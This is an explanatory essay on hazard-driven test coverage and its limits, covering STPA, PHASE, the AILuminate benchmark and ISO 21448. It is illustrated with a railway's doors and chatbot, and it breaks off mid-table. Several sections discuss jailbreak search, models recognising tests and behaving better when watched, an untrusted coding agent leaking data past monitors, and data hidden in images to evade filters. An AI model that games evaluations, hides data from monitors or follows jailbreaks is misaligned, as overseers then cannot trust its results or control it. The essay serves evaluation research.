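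Suppose testers can run 1,000 tests and split them equally among 20 hazards, 50 for each. The system handles 19 of the hazards perfectly but fails in 5% of cases involving the other. The chance that the 50 tests for that hazard reveal at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the hazard arises in 1% of ordinary cases, 1,000 random tests have only about a 39% chance of revealing a failure. If it arises in 20% of ordinary cases, random tests are almost certain to reveal one, so they do better than the hazard-based tests.

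If the dangerous condition isn't on the list, testers who spend their whole budget on the 20 listed hazards may never create it. Random tests still have a 39% chance of finding the failure when the condition arises in 1% of cases.

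## Can the method be applied to general-purpose models and agents?

The pod, the shuttle and the robot arm each had one job, so engineers could list the ways in which that job might go wrong. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has no fixed job. Suppose a railway pays for access to one and uses it in three ways:

| Use | Possible hazard |
|---|---|
| Answering passengers' questions | The chatbot tells someone how to force the doors open between stations |
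| Writing software for the door controller | The new code skips a check of the doorway |
| Summarising accident reports | The summary leaves out an injury |

The model is the same in all three cases, but tests for one of these hazards provide almost no evidence about the other two. It's also unclear who should write the list of hazards. The company that trained the model doesn't know how the railway's doors work, and the railway can't retrain the model or see much of its inner workings.

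Agents are AI systems that take actions, such as booking a flight or running code. In *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can make claims about an agent's reliability without first defining the tasks and contexts it supports. But there are thousands of tasks, and testing an agent properly on all of them would take immense effort.

They propose giving a task a thorough benchmark (a standard set of tests) only when cheaper research benchmarks suggest that some product is nearly ready for it. Testers then check whether the agent can do the task, then whether it stays within its permitted tasks. They check how it handles confidential data, user control and unusual situations only after that, and whether it resists attacks later still.

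The check on permitted tasks matters most for a hazard list. If the railway's chatbot can only discuss timetables and tickets, analysts have a manageable number of hazards to consider. But the restriction then becomes a mitigation, so testers have to check that it holds when a passenger asks about something else.

### Hostile users and new abilities

A low failure rate is less reassuring for a chatbot than for a door sensor, because passengers rarely try to fool the sensor but some users will try to get harmful answers out of the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one phrasing in 10,000. Ordinary users would seldom come across it. An attacker whose program tries phrasings at random would have a 95% chance of finding one within 29,956 attempts, and could then publish it for others to use. An attacker who learns from each refusal would probably need far fewer attempts.

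New abilities can also make a hazard list out of date. A chatbot that can only write text can't email a customer database to a stranger, but it can once somebody connects it to the database and an email account. Retraining can do the same if the new version is good at something the old one couldn't do, such as finding security flaws in software.

### Analysing the system around the model

Mylius (2025) argues in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that analysts should look at the whole system in which a company deploys a model. That system may include filters on what users type, monitors on what the model produces, identity checks, human moderators and an emergency procedure. The parts might each work well alone but be unsafe in combination, as with the camera and the warning chime on the train doors.

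*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis, treating the model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The researchers found hazards that included an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed while it still contained validation errors. Testing the language model alone would not reveal either one. The researchers turned the hazards into 29 principles and tied each to a specific point in the code that enforces it, so testers at least know where to look.

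But testing whole systems is harder. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, warns that moving from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the results. A failure in one run may come from the model, a filter, a web page that changed overnight or another agent.

### STPA at an AI company

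According to Mylius, the companies that build the most capable models do not describe in detail any structured method for finding hazards. Their published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. The finding covers documents from 2024 and 2025, and a company could use a structured method without publishing it. But outsiders then could not know how the company looked for hazards or what it might have missed.

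Mylius demonstrates STPA on an agent that helps an AI company with its own research. The agent can read and change sensitive code and use a web browser, and the company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent. The safeguards include a weaker but trusted model that looks for suspicious work, a human auditor, and a team that can shut the agent down.

The analysis starts from six losses and 18 hazards, but Mylius follows only one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company, through the remaining steps. He explains in detail four of the unsafe control actions he finds. He chose them for variety and doesn't claim they are the most important.

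One of the four is that the responsible team takes too long to shut the agent down after it tries to leak data. No set of prompts could test this because the controller is a group of people. The company would have to stage a leak as a drill and time the team's response. The team might behave differently if it knows about the drill in advance.

The demonstration shows that analysts can describe an AI company in STPA's terms and find causes that involve people and management as well as software. It is weaker evidence that STPA can produce a good hazard list for such a company, because the 18 hazards came from an earlier threat model, an account of how the agent might cause harm. The demonstration was unlikely to reveal any hazard that the threat model left out. It also covers only the time after deployment and uses a hypothetical system instead of a real company's.

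Mylius compares STPA only with an earlier safety argument for the same scenario, which wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so it's not very surprising that STPA found extra causes. He accepts that other structured methods might find the same ones.

He recommends that companies try STPA on one threat model, with one or two people, and compare the results with those of their current methods. As evidence that this takes little staff time, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google concluded that an earlier analysis would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot was about the reliability of Google's services, so it's only indirect evidence about AI agents.

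### PHASE

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA for systems that learn and named the result Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They developed it on three cases: a statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards.

The four steps of STPA remain, with these changes:

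| Step | What PHASE adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and boundaries | Social harms, and boundaries around how people develop and use the system | Loss of a patient's privacy |
| Control structure | Parts that can change roles | The sepsis warning becomes a controller if the hospital requires doctors to act on it |
| Unsafe control actions | More attention to social context than to exact timing | Developers choose a poor threshold for an image filter |
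| Loss scenarios | Changes in what the system can do | A retrained model outpaces its safeguards |

The sepsis case shows why testing the model alone isn't enough. An audit could find the warnings acceptably accurate, but a doctor who trusts them too much could still misdiagnose a baby. Analysts find this hazard only if they include the doctor in the control structure.

The image generators are closest to a general-purpose model, and Rismani and colleagues had the most trouble deciding what to include when analyzing them. A boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague for analysts to tell whether anyone inside it could control a given hazard. The researchers therefore drew the boundary around producing and sharing a storyboard, where people can control the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish.

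This is a sensible solution, but the analysis covers only one use of a general-purpose system. Somebody who uses the same generator to illustrate medical leaflets would need another analysis, though they could reuse some of the first, such as the part about how developers collected the training images.

The broader losses also make it harder to decide when testing is finished. The list for the storyboards includes "loss of creativity", which artists may have good reason to worry about, but it isn't obvious what test would exercise the hazard behind it or what result would show that a mitigation works. Engineers could leave such items out of the coverage score and monitor them another way, as long as they don't claim to have covered the whole list.

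None of the three PHASE cases involved an agent, so there is little evidence of how well the method works on agents. The lead author carried out the analyses, and co-authors and outside experts checked them. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts' values affect the results, and suggest that several different analysts compare their lists.

### Benchmarks organised by hazard

Many developers test against a ready-made list instead. One of the best-known is AILuminate, a benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and researchers. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe its 12 hazard categories:

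- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- **Nonphysical:** intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy.
- **Contextual:** sexual content and specialised advice, which are harmful only in some settings.

The benchmark has 24,000 English prompts, split equally between a practice set and a confidential official set. Each set has 1,000 prompts per category. Half the prompts come from a "naive" user who asks for something harmful directly, and half from a user who knows a little about AI safety and might, for example, claim to be a researcher. Several language models judge each answer, and people check a small share of the verdicts.

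The current version number of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, is a little unclear. Version 1.1 came out on 11 February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), and MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* also uses that number. But in June 2026 another MLCommons page still called the benchmark version 1.0. That page also listed Chinese as both available and in development.

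AILuminate meets some of the requirements of hazard-driven adequacy. It has a written list of hazards, a rule for judging each answer, and plenty of tests for every category. Testers can also exercise the condition easily, because a user asking for help with a crime is the situation that a refusal should handle. If a chatbot passed all 1,000 prompts in a category, and those prompts were a random sample of the requests that matter, testers could rule out a failure rate above about 0.3%.

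But the grades allow some failures. They mostly depend on how a chatbot compares with a reference system, which is the worse of the two best-scoring small open models. A chatbot gets "Good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as the reference. Suppose the reference fails on 20 of the 1,000 prompts about violent crime. A chatbot that fails on 29 is still "Good", although under hazard-driven adequacy a single failure would leave the item uncovered.

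AILuminate's "Excellent" grade has a fixed limit of 0.1% unacceptable answers. Over the 12,000 official prompts this allows 12 unacceptable answers, and all 12 could be in the same category, where the failure rate would be 1.2%. The separate grade for that category would show the problem, but a buyer who looked only at the overall grade would miss it.

A bigger problem is that a working group agreed on the list's categories for chatbots in general, without tracing them to losses in a particular deployment. Ghosh and colleagues state that their taxonomy is for hazardous content and that they did not develop it to assess the risk of actual harm. The railway could learn from the grades whether its chatbot helps people make bombs, but not whether it misdirects passengers during an evacuation.

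The category for specialised advice shows the difference. Medical advice passes if it comes with a suitable disclaimer, and labellers are told not to judge its accuracy. A chatbot could recommend ten times the correct dose of a drug, add that the user should consult a doctor, and pass. For a hospital, the hazard is the wrong dose, which a disclaimer only weakly mitigates.

Matching results to categories is also a problem. AILuminate counts an unacceptable answer under the prompt's category. If a prompt designed to produce defamation leads to advice on committing fraud, the failure counts under defamation, and the score for nonviolent crimes doesn't change. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's tool, which linked tests to safety requirements by comparing words, had a similar weakness.

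AILuminate is therefore better described as a large sample of harmful topics than as a test of a system's hazards. It is still useful for comparing products because it gives every product the same test. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the wider family of AILuminate benchmarks has covered 109 models. A company could also check its own hazard list against AILuminate's categories to see whether it has left out an obvious danger.

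### Attacks and longer conversations

AILuminate's own developers warn that an expert attacker would get unacceptable answers much more often, and that the benchmark doesn't cover dangers that develop over a long conversation. It also doesn't test what an agent does with tools.

PRISM Eval is a company that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In an early result, the success rate of its prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. Techniques that worked on one model often worked less well on another. A fixed set of prompts can't adapt in this way, so a chatbot could do well on the official set and still be easy to attack.

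Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly found that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in normal use, but every model tested was less safe when users attempted jailbreaks.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces a separate jailbreak benchmark, which measures how far a model's safety falls under attack. MLCommons hoped to reach version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, but in June its website still listed version 0.5, a draft. The benchmark keeps the same 12 categories, so it adds some of the ways a listed hazard could come about, but no new hazards.

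### When a model recognises a test

An edge sensor reacts to a dummy just as it reacts to a passenger, but a language model may behave differently if something about a prompt reveals that it comes from a test. Evaluators worry that models increasingly notice when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that evaluators are losing the ability to test models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

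If an agent can detect that it is being tested, testers can't be sure that a test has exercised a hazard. For example, a list might include an agent copying confidential files when nobody is monitoring it. If the agent detects the test, the testers haven't created that condition, however realistic the files look. Although the result looks like a success in the log, it should be counted with the tests that never exercised the hazard.

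If a model behaves perfectly in the tests it recognises and fails at its normal rate in the rest, it raises the number of tests needed in the same way as a judge who misses some of the failures. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 tests without a failure if the model recognises none of them, 598 if it recognises half and 2,995 if it recognises 90%, while no number is enough if it recognises them all.

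Testers need to know what share of the tests the model recognises, which is difficult. Selsam, who works with these models, gave a warning but not a measured rate. Even a measured rate might not apply to another set of tests, because a model could easily recognise a crude multiple-choice question as a test but not a copy of a real office task. A model could also recognise a test without showing it in its answer.

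Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results apply outside the test setting. He also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks for the sake of some long-term goal. That evidence is reassuring about deliberate deception but less so about test results, because a model doesn't need a long-term goal to be more careful when a prompt looks like an exam question.

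Testers can partly avoid the problem by testing the safeguards outside the model. With the train doors, testers forced the camera's network to report a clear doorway and checked the edge sensor. In the system that Mylius analyses, one team trains substitute models to attack the safeguards, and staged attacks regularly test the monitors and the human auditor. If a monitor catches a substitute model, that is evidence that the monitor works, whether or not the original model would have behaved well.

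The substitute has to imitate the real agent well, however, and the real agent might try something no one on the team thought of. One of the monitors in this design is a second copy of the untrusted agent, so it might recognise a staged attack too. The weaker trusted model is probably less likely to recognise one, but it may miss attacks that a stronger model would catch.

### When an update undoes a mitigation

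A mitigation can also pass its tests and later stop working. In their case studies, Rismani and colleagues found loss scenarios in which retraining, an update or a wider range of uses goes beyond what the safeguards were meant to handle. They identified these scenarios by analysis and didn't measure how often they occur. Still, a team that treats a refusal as a mitigation should expect to test it again after retraining, because the refusal depends on weights that retraining changes.

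Testing a general-purpose model against a list of hazards could become expensive. Ruling out a 1% failure rate for each of 20 hazards takes 5,980 tests without a failure, so repeating them after monthly updates would take 71,760 tests a year. That is affordable if each test is a single prompt and a computer can judge the answer, but much less affordable if each test is a long agent task and an expert has to read the log.

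Time may limit evaluations more than money does. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, five business days to evaluate the model Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, which NPR also describes, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Mylius suggests that a control structure would help engineers see which control actions a change affects and update that part of the analysis. If the railway replaces the model behind its chatbot, it has to repeat the tests that depend on the model's answers, but it may not have to repeat a test showing that the chatbot has no connection to the door controller.

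Even a mitigation that hasn't changed may become less effective when the model is updated. A filter that caught every attempt by the old model to send out confidential data might miss data that the new model encodes in an innocent-looking picture. Testers therefore need to check whether an update changes what a mitigation has to stop, as well as whether it changes the mitigation itself.

Testers also need to know which version they tested. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists mixing up results from different model versions as a hazard. If 150 of the 299 clean tests came from last month's model, the current model has passed only 149, which rules out failure rates above about 2%.

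### The case for a short list

Developers of the most capable models have mostly taken a different approach. As Mylius explains, they set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks and promise protective measures once a model reaches them. The thresholds cover a few abilities that could cause enormous damage, such as helping somebody build a biological weapon, so they amount to a very short hazard list.

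The main argument for a short list of hazards is that some harms are so much worse than others that they deserve most of the effort. With about 90,000 tests, a company could rule out a 1% failure rate for each of 300 hazards, or a 0.01% rate for each of three. If one of the three could kill thousands of people, the second choice seems better. Mylius, who favours systematic analysis, agrees that when threat modelling has already identified hazards of particular concern, companies should focus on preventing those instead of trying to cover everything.

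Capabilities are also more practical to test for than other items on a list, because they depend less on where people use the model. A wrong dose is a hazard only in some settings, but a model that can't help anyone build a weapon should be unable to do so in a hospital, on a railway or in the hands of an attacker. One set of tests could then cover many deployments, and there would be no need to test the safeguards against that danger. This makes the lack of a fixed task much less of a problem.

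The advantage disappears once the model passes the threshold, because the company then has to show that its safeguards work, which hostile users and updates make difficult. Testers can also underestimate a model if they don't try hard enough to bring out its abilities, or if it recognises the test and holds back. Even a model correctly judged to be below the threshold might pass it later if somebody retrains it or gives it better tools.

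A short list can also be wrong about which hazards matter most. Mylius proposes using STPA to check the coverage of existing safety arguments, and notes that analysts who are short of time can concentrate on one loss. They still have to draw the full control structure, but need to follow up only the unsafe control actions that could lead to that loss. A company could then prioritize catastrophic harms while looking for ways they could happen that its threat model had missed.

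The railway would still need its own list of hazards, because a model could be far below every threshold for weapons and hacking and yet write door software that skips the second check of the doorway.

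## Does the completeness problem move to the hazard list?

A railway that tests every item on its own hazard list and finds that every mitigation works has met the criterion. The list may still leave something out. Here is the objection as an argument:

1. Testers calculate coverage over the items on the hazard list.
2. People write the list from a model of the system, and they can leave things out of both.
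3. A team can therefore reach 100% coverage however many hazards are missing from the list.

The premises are true and the conclusion follows, so supporters of hazard-driven testing can only argue about how much it matters.

Nuclear engineers have had much the same argument. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US analysis of nuclear accidents. The critic says that a finite analysis can't cover an infinite list of possible accidents, and worries about the ones nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this, but not the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because an analysis of whatever people built instead would also be incomplete. Likewise, a railway that gives up on hazard lists still has to choose its tests by some other method, which may also leave things out.

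### The part of the risk that the tests don't limit

Kaplan and Garrick propose adding a category called "other" to the list, for everything the analysts haven't thought of. For hazard-driven testing, this gives

R = e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + … + eₙpₙ + U

Here R is the total rate of serious harm, eᵢ is how often hazard i threatens, and pᵢ is the share of those cases in which its mitigation fails. U is the rate of harm from hazards that aren't on the list. (If one accident involves two hazards, the sum counts it twice and slightly overstates the risk.)

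Tests can put a limit on each p, but not on U. If the testers sample realistic cases, the limit on each p also covers causes nobody listed. For example, a late passenger getting caught counts as a failure of the doors, whether or not an analyst thought of the chime.

Suppose tests have shown that the two listed door hazards each cause at most one serious injury per 100,000 hours, or at most 2 together. Suppose also that passengers need to escape from a stopped train once every 20,000 hours, and that the doors stay shut each time because nobody designed them to open in that situation. If one person is seriously hurt each time, this unlisted hazard adds 5 injuries per 100,000 hours, which brings the total to at most 7. Making the mitigations for the listed hazards ten times more reliable would lower that maximum only to 5.2.

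These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. A rare hazard that isn't on the list can contribute a lot to the total because nobody has built a mitigation for it.

Some published formulas leave out U. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, add up the risk over all known combinations of a triggering condition, a hazardous behaviour and a hazardous event. In one of their examples, a plate of ice falls from a truck, and the automated vehicle behind it swerves and endangers a vehicle in the next lane. They multiply the probability of the falling ice by the probability that the vehicle then swerves, and so on up to the injury. They explicitly assume that harm comes only from identified combinations, which amounts to setting U to zero.

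### One missing variable

The model of the train doors had four two-valued variables, which made 16 contexts. Suppose a team has tested the door controller in all 16, and then someone points out that the model has no variable for emergencies. Adding one makes 32 contexts. None of the tests took place during an emergency, so coverage falls from 100% to 50%, even though the train and the tests haven't changed.

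The missing half also includes contexts in which the right behaviour is the opposite of what the team tested for. In the first model, it is unsafe to open the doors when the train has stopped away from a platform, so a controller passes by keeping them shut. But if the train has stopped in a tunnel because it is on fire, keeping them shut could kill the passengers. The team never tested the doors in a fire, so a controller that would keep them shut in one could still pass.

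With three missing two-valued variables instead of one, the original tests would cover only an eighth of the contexts. But the share of contexts is a poor measure of risk, because emergencies make up half of the larger table and perhaps only a few minutes in several years of service. The fall to 50% shows that the score depends on the model, but it doesn't show how large U is.

A missing value can do as much harm as a missing variable. *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement* (2025), a thesis that applies STPA to a railway with doors on both the platform and the train, includes a case where an undetected passenger is between the two sets of doors when the train departs. In the four-variable model, a person is either in the doorway or not, so the model treats the doorway as clear when the passenger is in the gap. The two listed hazards don't cover this case either, because the doors haven't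 closed on anyone and aren't open. The thesis shows that STPA can find such a hazard if the analysts include the platform doors.

### Can reviewers find what is missing?

Supporters of hazard lists can reply that people can check the lists, while nobody can look through every image a camera might produce. Anyone who works for the railway, for example, can read two door hazards and ask what happens in a fire.

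This is a real advantage, but mostly at the top of the list. The driverless pod had only five hazards but more than 3,000 test scenarios, and a reviewer would struggle to notice a missing scenario. Reviewers who learned how the system works from the analysts' diagrams may also overlook the same things as the analysts.

Different methods of finding scenarios can produce different sets for the same problem, as Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) observe in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*. A reviewer who checks only whether the analysts followed their method could therefore approve a list that another method would have shown to be incomplete.

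### Does a systematic method solve the problem?

Another reply is that STPA requires analysts to check every control action in every context, instead of relying on the hazards they happen to think of.

Yang, Di and colleagues, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, make an unusually strong version of this claim. Engineers often start with a collection of traffic scenarios and can't tell which ones are missing. Yang and colleagues propose treating scenarios as results of interactions between the vehicle and its surroundings, both of which appear in the control structure. They argue that completeness is then "no longer theoretically impossible".

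They describe a control structure for a car that drives itself on motorways, with a strategic controller that sets the goal of the trip, a tactical controller that plans manoeuvres, and an operational controller that steers and brakes to follow the planned path. An analyst can work through every command in such a diagram, but the analysis is complete only for what the diagram includes, just as the team's tests of all 16 contexts were complete only for a model that didn't include fires.

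Yang and colleagues also simplify the surroundings. They start from a broad description of driving conditions, including roads, weather, other road users and radio links, but keep only a few elements so the analysis stays manageable. They report 13 hazards and 24 control flows, but the control flows leave out the tactical controller, which they consider the most critical. They leave the detailed model of the surroundings and the safety analysis for later papers. So they give a reason to think completeness might be possible, but they don't show that anyone has achieved it.

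A reviewer may still notice that the diagram has no line from the fire alarm to the door controller, but is much less likely to notice if the diagram leaves out the fire alarm.

### Are the worst losses the easiest to name?

An incomplete list would matter less if it left out only minor hazards. People tend to think of disasters first, and they can recognize without a diagram that passengers could die in a fire. U might then consist mostly of hazards that cause bruises or delays.

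This seems right about losses but less so about hazards. "A passenger dies" is probably the first loss anyone at the railway would write down, and it covers deaths in a fire. But even with a complete list of losses, the analysts could miss a hazard because they failed to ask what the doors do when a burning train stops in a tunnel.

What counts as a loss also depends on whom the analysts have in mind. Putze and colleagues note that the car industry's safety standards define harm as injury to people, while a more general guide for standards also includes damage to property. An analyst who applied the narrow definition to the railway's chatbot could leave out the theft of customers' data and still follow the standard.

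### Can monitoring catch the rest?

The railway can also keep looking for hazards after the trains enter service. Whenever something unexpected happens, it adds the hazard to the list, builds a mitigation and tests it, so U should shrink over time.

A period without surprises is also evidence that U is small. Kaplan and Garrick suggest using Bayes' theorem, which combines earlier beliefs with new evidence, to work out how strong this evidence is. The zero-failure bound is a simpler way to do this. If no unlisted hazard has hurt anyone in T hours, the railway can say with 95% confidence that U is below about 3/T. With 100 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year, the railway would need about seven months to show that U is below one injury in 100,000 hours. Showing that it is below one in 10 million hours would take 60 years, and the railway would probably change the trains several times before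 then.

But Kaplan and Garrick's way of counting surprises always gives zero, however many there have been. They say that scenarios in the "other" category have never occurred, because analysts would have added them to the list if they had. Suppose three unlisted hazards injured passengers in the first 300,000 hours, and the railway added each one to its list. By this method, its records now contain no injuries from unlisted hazards, but it would be wrong to conclude that U is below one in 100,000 hours. The railway has to fix the list first, then count injuries from hazards that aren't on it.

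Staff also have to recognise surprises. If passengers escape from a smoky carriage by forcing the doors, the railway might record a fire and a damaged door without noticing that the doors should have opened. Monitoring works much better when staff report such near misses, because the railway can then learn about the hazard before anyone dies.

### The same problem in input coverage

Testers who measure input coverage have the same problem, because they have to choose what to cover. If they divide the inputs by the train's movement, its position, the doors and the doorway, they get the same 16 combinations as the hazard analysis and leave out fires just as easily. Sahu and Carlan's weather labels left out fog in the same way.

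Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that scenario coverage might never become complete, even with unlimited data, if engineers collect the data in the wrong way. They also looked for published thresholds for how much scenario coverage is enough and found none.

The full input space includes every picture a camera could take of a burning carriage, so in one sense it has no gaps. But nobody can test all the pictures, and once testers group them into classes, they can leave out a class that matters.

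Random sampling from real service comes closest to avoiding the choice, because fires appear in the sample at their natural rate whether or not anyone has thought of them. But if passengers need to escape once in 20,000 hours, testers would have to observe about 60,000 hours of service to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The car industry has a standard that deals with this problem directly, ISO 21448 on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF (ISO, 2022). It covers dangers that arise because a system's specification or abilities fall short, even if nothing has broken. For example, an emergency braking system might mistake a shadow for a pedestrian.

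The standard divides scenarios into four areas. It was written for road vehicles, but the train doors can illustrate it:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a passenger boards and the doors wait | Area 2: a late passenger steps in during the chime |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd piece of luggage that nobody considered and the camera handles well | Area 3: a fire in a tunnel, before anyone has thought of it |

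Developers have to bring the risk from Areas 2 and 3 down to an acceptable level. Hazard-driven adequacy covers only Area 2, so a company couldn't meet the standard by testing its hazard list alone. It also has to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. Betschinske and colleagues say the recommended methods include exploring real traffic and long-term fleet testing. Developers must then argue that the system is safe enough to release, and monitor it in use to check, among other things, whether their estimate of the remaining risk was right.

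*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating this risk. An example for emergency braking shows how one of them works. The system sometimes brakes for no reason, and the car behind may then crash into it. The developers decide that this unintended braking should happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If A is the acceptable rate per kilometre and α is the permitted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous, the car must drive

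τ = −ln α / A

kilometres without braking unintentionally. If drivers cause one rear-end collision per million kilometres (an invented figure) and α is 5%, that is about 3 million kilometres. If only one unintended braking in 50 would lead to a collision, the acceptable rate is 50 times higher and 60,000 kilometres are enough.

A test drive like this covers triggers that nobody has thought of, as long as the routes resemble normal use. The drivers count the braking whether the car reacted to a shadow, a cloud of steam or something no engineer would have imagined. But Betschinske and colleagues repeat the calculation for each hazardous behaviour that the analysts have identified, so a behaviour that nobody has identified has no acceptable rate and no required distance. The drive therefore limits how often a known hazard could occur, even from unknown causes, but provides much weaker evidence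 about unknown hazards, which the drivers might notice only by chance.

Even this takes a lot of driving. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce it, including simulation and tests of selected scenarios. All had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

The standard also has a weakness at the start of the process, where analysts can drop a hazardous behaviour from further work if they judge that each of its hazards is either generally controllable or harmless. Putze and colleagues object that a generally controllable hazard can still occasionally hurt someone. U may therefore include hazards that analysts found and then dropped. Putze and colleagues also point out that the clauses on identifying hazards, looking for triggers and planning the tests don't require anyone to quantify the risk.

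Developers of general-purpose AI could borrow the distinction between known and unknown scenarios, but the evidence would be harder to collect. ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from the standard, and trials with ordinary users wouldn't reveal what a determined attacker could make a chatbot do.

### Writing the doubt into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer could simply write that the tests covered 100% of the hazard list and conclude that the train is safe. A better safety case would treat the completeness of the list as a separate claim with its own evidence:

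| Claim | Evidence | Doubt to record |
|---|---|---|
| The mitigations for the listed hazards work | Results of the tests | A poor mitigation may have passed by luck |
| The list leaves out no hazard that matters | The control structure, the method used, and the reviewers' comments | The model has no variable for emergencies |
| The railway will notice a hazard that is missing | Reports of accidents and near misses | Staff may record a door problem as a fire |

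The doubts should be specific. "There may be unknown hazards" is true of every train, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to run this one. It is more useful for analysts to know which types of hazard they have found and which they haven't investigated, as Taylor (1981) asks in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*. If the analysts of the train doors had written that they hadn't considered emergencies, a regulator could have refused to approve the doors until they did.

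Assumptions belong in the safety case for the same reason. A developer who uses the formula from Putze and colleagues should state that it counts only identified combinations. Otherwise, a reader may mistake the result for the total risk.

The developer can also set aside part of the tolerable risk for hazards that aren't on the list. Suppose the railway accepts up to 5 serious injuries per 100,000 hours, and its tests show that the listed hazards cause at most 2. That leaves 3 for unlisted hazards. To be 95% confident that unlisted hazards cause no more than 3, the railway would need about 100,000 hours of service without a serious injury from one. If it doesn't have those hours yet, it can start with a few trains and watch them closely.

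The doubts about the separate claims also add up, so Betschinske and colleagues add the permitted errors when they combine two estimates. If the railway allows a 5% chance of error in the test results and a 10% chance that U is larger than it assumed, it can have at least 85% confidence in the total. The 10% would probably be a judgement rather than a measurement, so the 85% is only a rough guide. Reporting the tests' 95% confidence level would still be less honest, because it leaves out the doubt about U.

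### What moves and what remains

The completeness problem does move to the hazard list, but it is smaller there. Asking "what if there's a fire?" adds 16 contexts to the door analysis, and the team can test the controller in all of them the same day. No single question would help as much if the team were trying to cover every image.

U is the part that remains. No number of further tests on its listed hazards would teach the railway anything about the fire. To find out what the list leaves out, the railway needs evidence from elsewhere, such as near misses in service or a second list written by people who haven't seen the first.

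## How much do hazard analyses miss, and can the gap be estimated?

The railway could look for hazards missing from its list by comparing the list with a second team's or with later accidents. Researchers have done both for other systems and found that some of the analyses missed a great deal. But people who teach or promote STPA ran many of these comparisons, and they reported much more about what other methods missed than about what STPA missed.

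### Comparing two teams' lists

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) summarises a 2017 comparison by researchers at MIT and the US Air Force. Two separate teams of experts analysed the same drone, which had software for detecting and avoiding other aircraft. One team used STPA, and the other used functional hazard analysis (FHA), a standard method in which analysts go through an aircraft's functions and ask what happens if each one fails.

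The researchers looked at nine types of unsafe coordination between the drone's controllers. FHA found nothing in five of the types, which contained about 45% of the known dangerous scenarios. In the other four types, it missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had found. If both percentages refer to the same set of scenarios, FHA missed

45% + 0.55 × 55% ≈ 75%

of them. That is a lot, but the figure treats STPA's findings as the full set, so STPA's own score could only be perfect. If the FHA team had found 20 dangers that the STPA team overlooked, the 75% would be exactly the same. The researchers also chose coordination as the topic because they were extending STPA to handle it better.

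STPA seems to have weak spots. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator* (2024), flight testers who used it on an experimental aircraft found risks they might otherwise have missed, but they had difficulty identifying the specific ways hardware or software could fail. Engineers usually look for those with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they consider how each part of a system could fail. A team that used only STPA might therefore miss some hazards that an older method such as FMEA would catch.

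In a larger comparison from the chemical industry, seven European teams analysed the same ammonia store (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). Teams that ranked the dangers by probability could reach completely different conclusions from teams that ranked them by consequences alone. Even the teams that used probabilities gave very different frequencies for the same scenario, although they largely agreed on the ranking. None of the teams was trying to promote a method, so the study is more neutral than the comparisons of STPA. But it mostly measured how much the teams disagreed about known dangers, not how many dangers all seven overlooked.

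Something similar happens with AI. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three methods to an AI company that uses a coding agent internally. Each method drew attention to a different kind of problem:

| Method | What the analysts examined | One of the findings |
|---|---|---|
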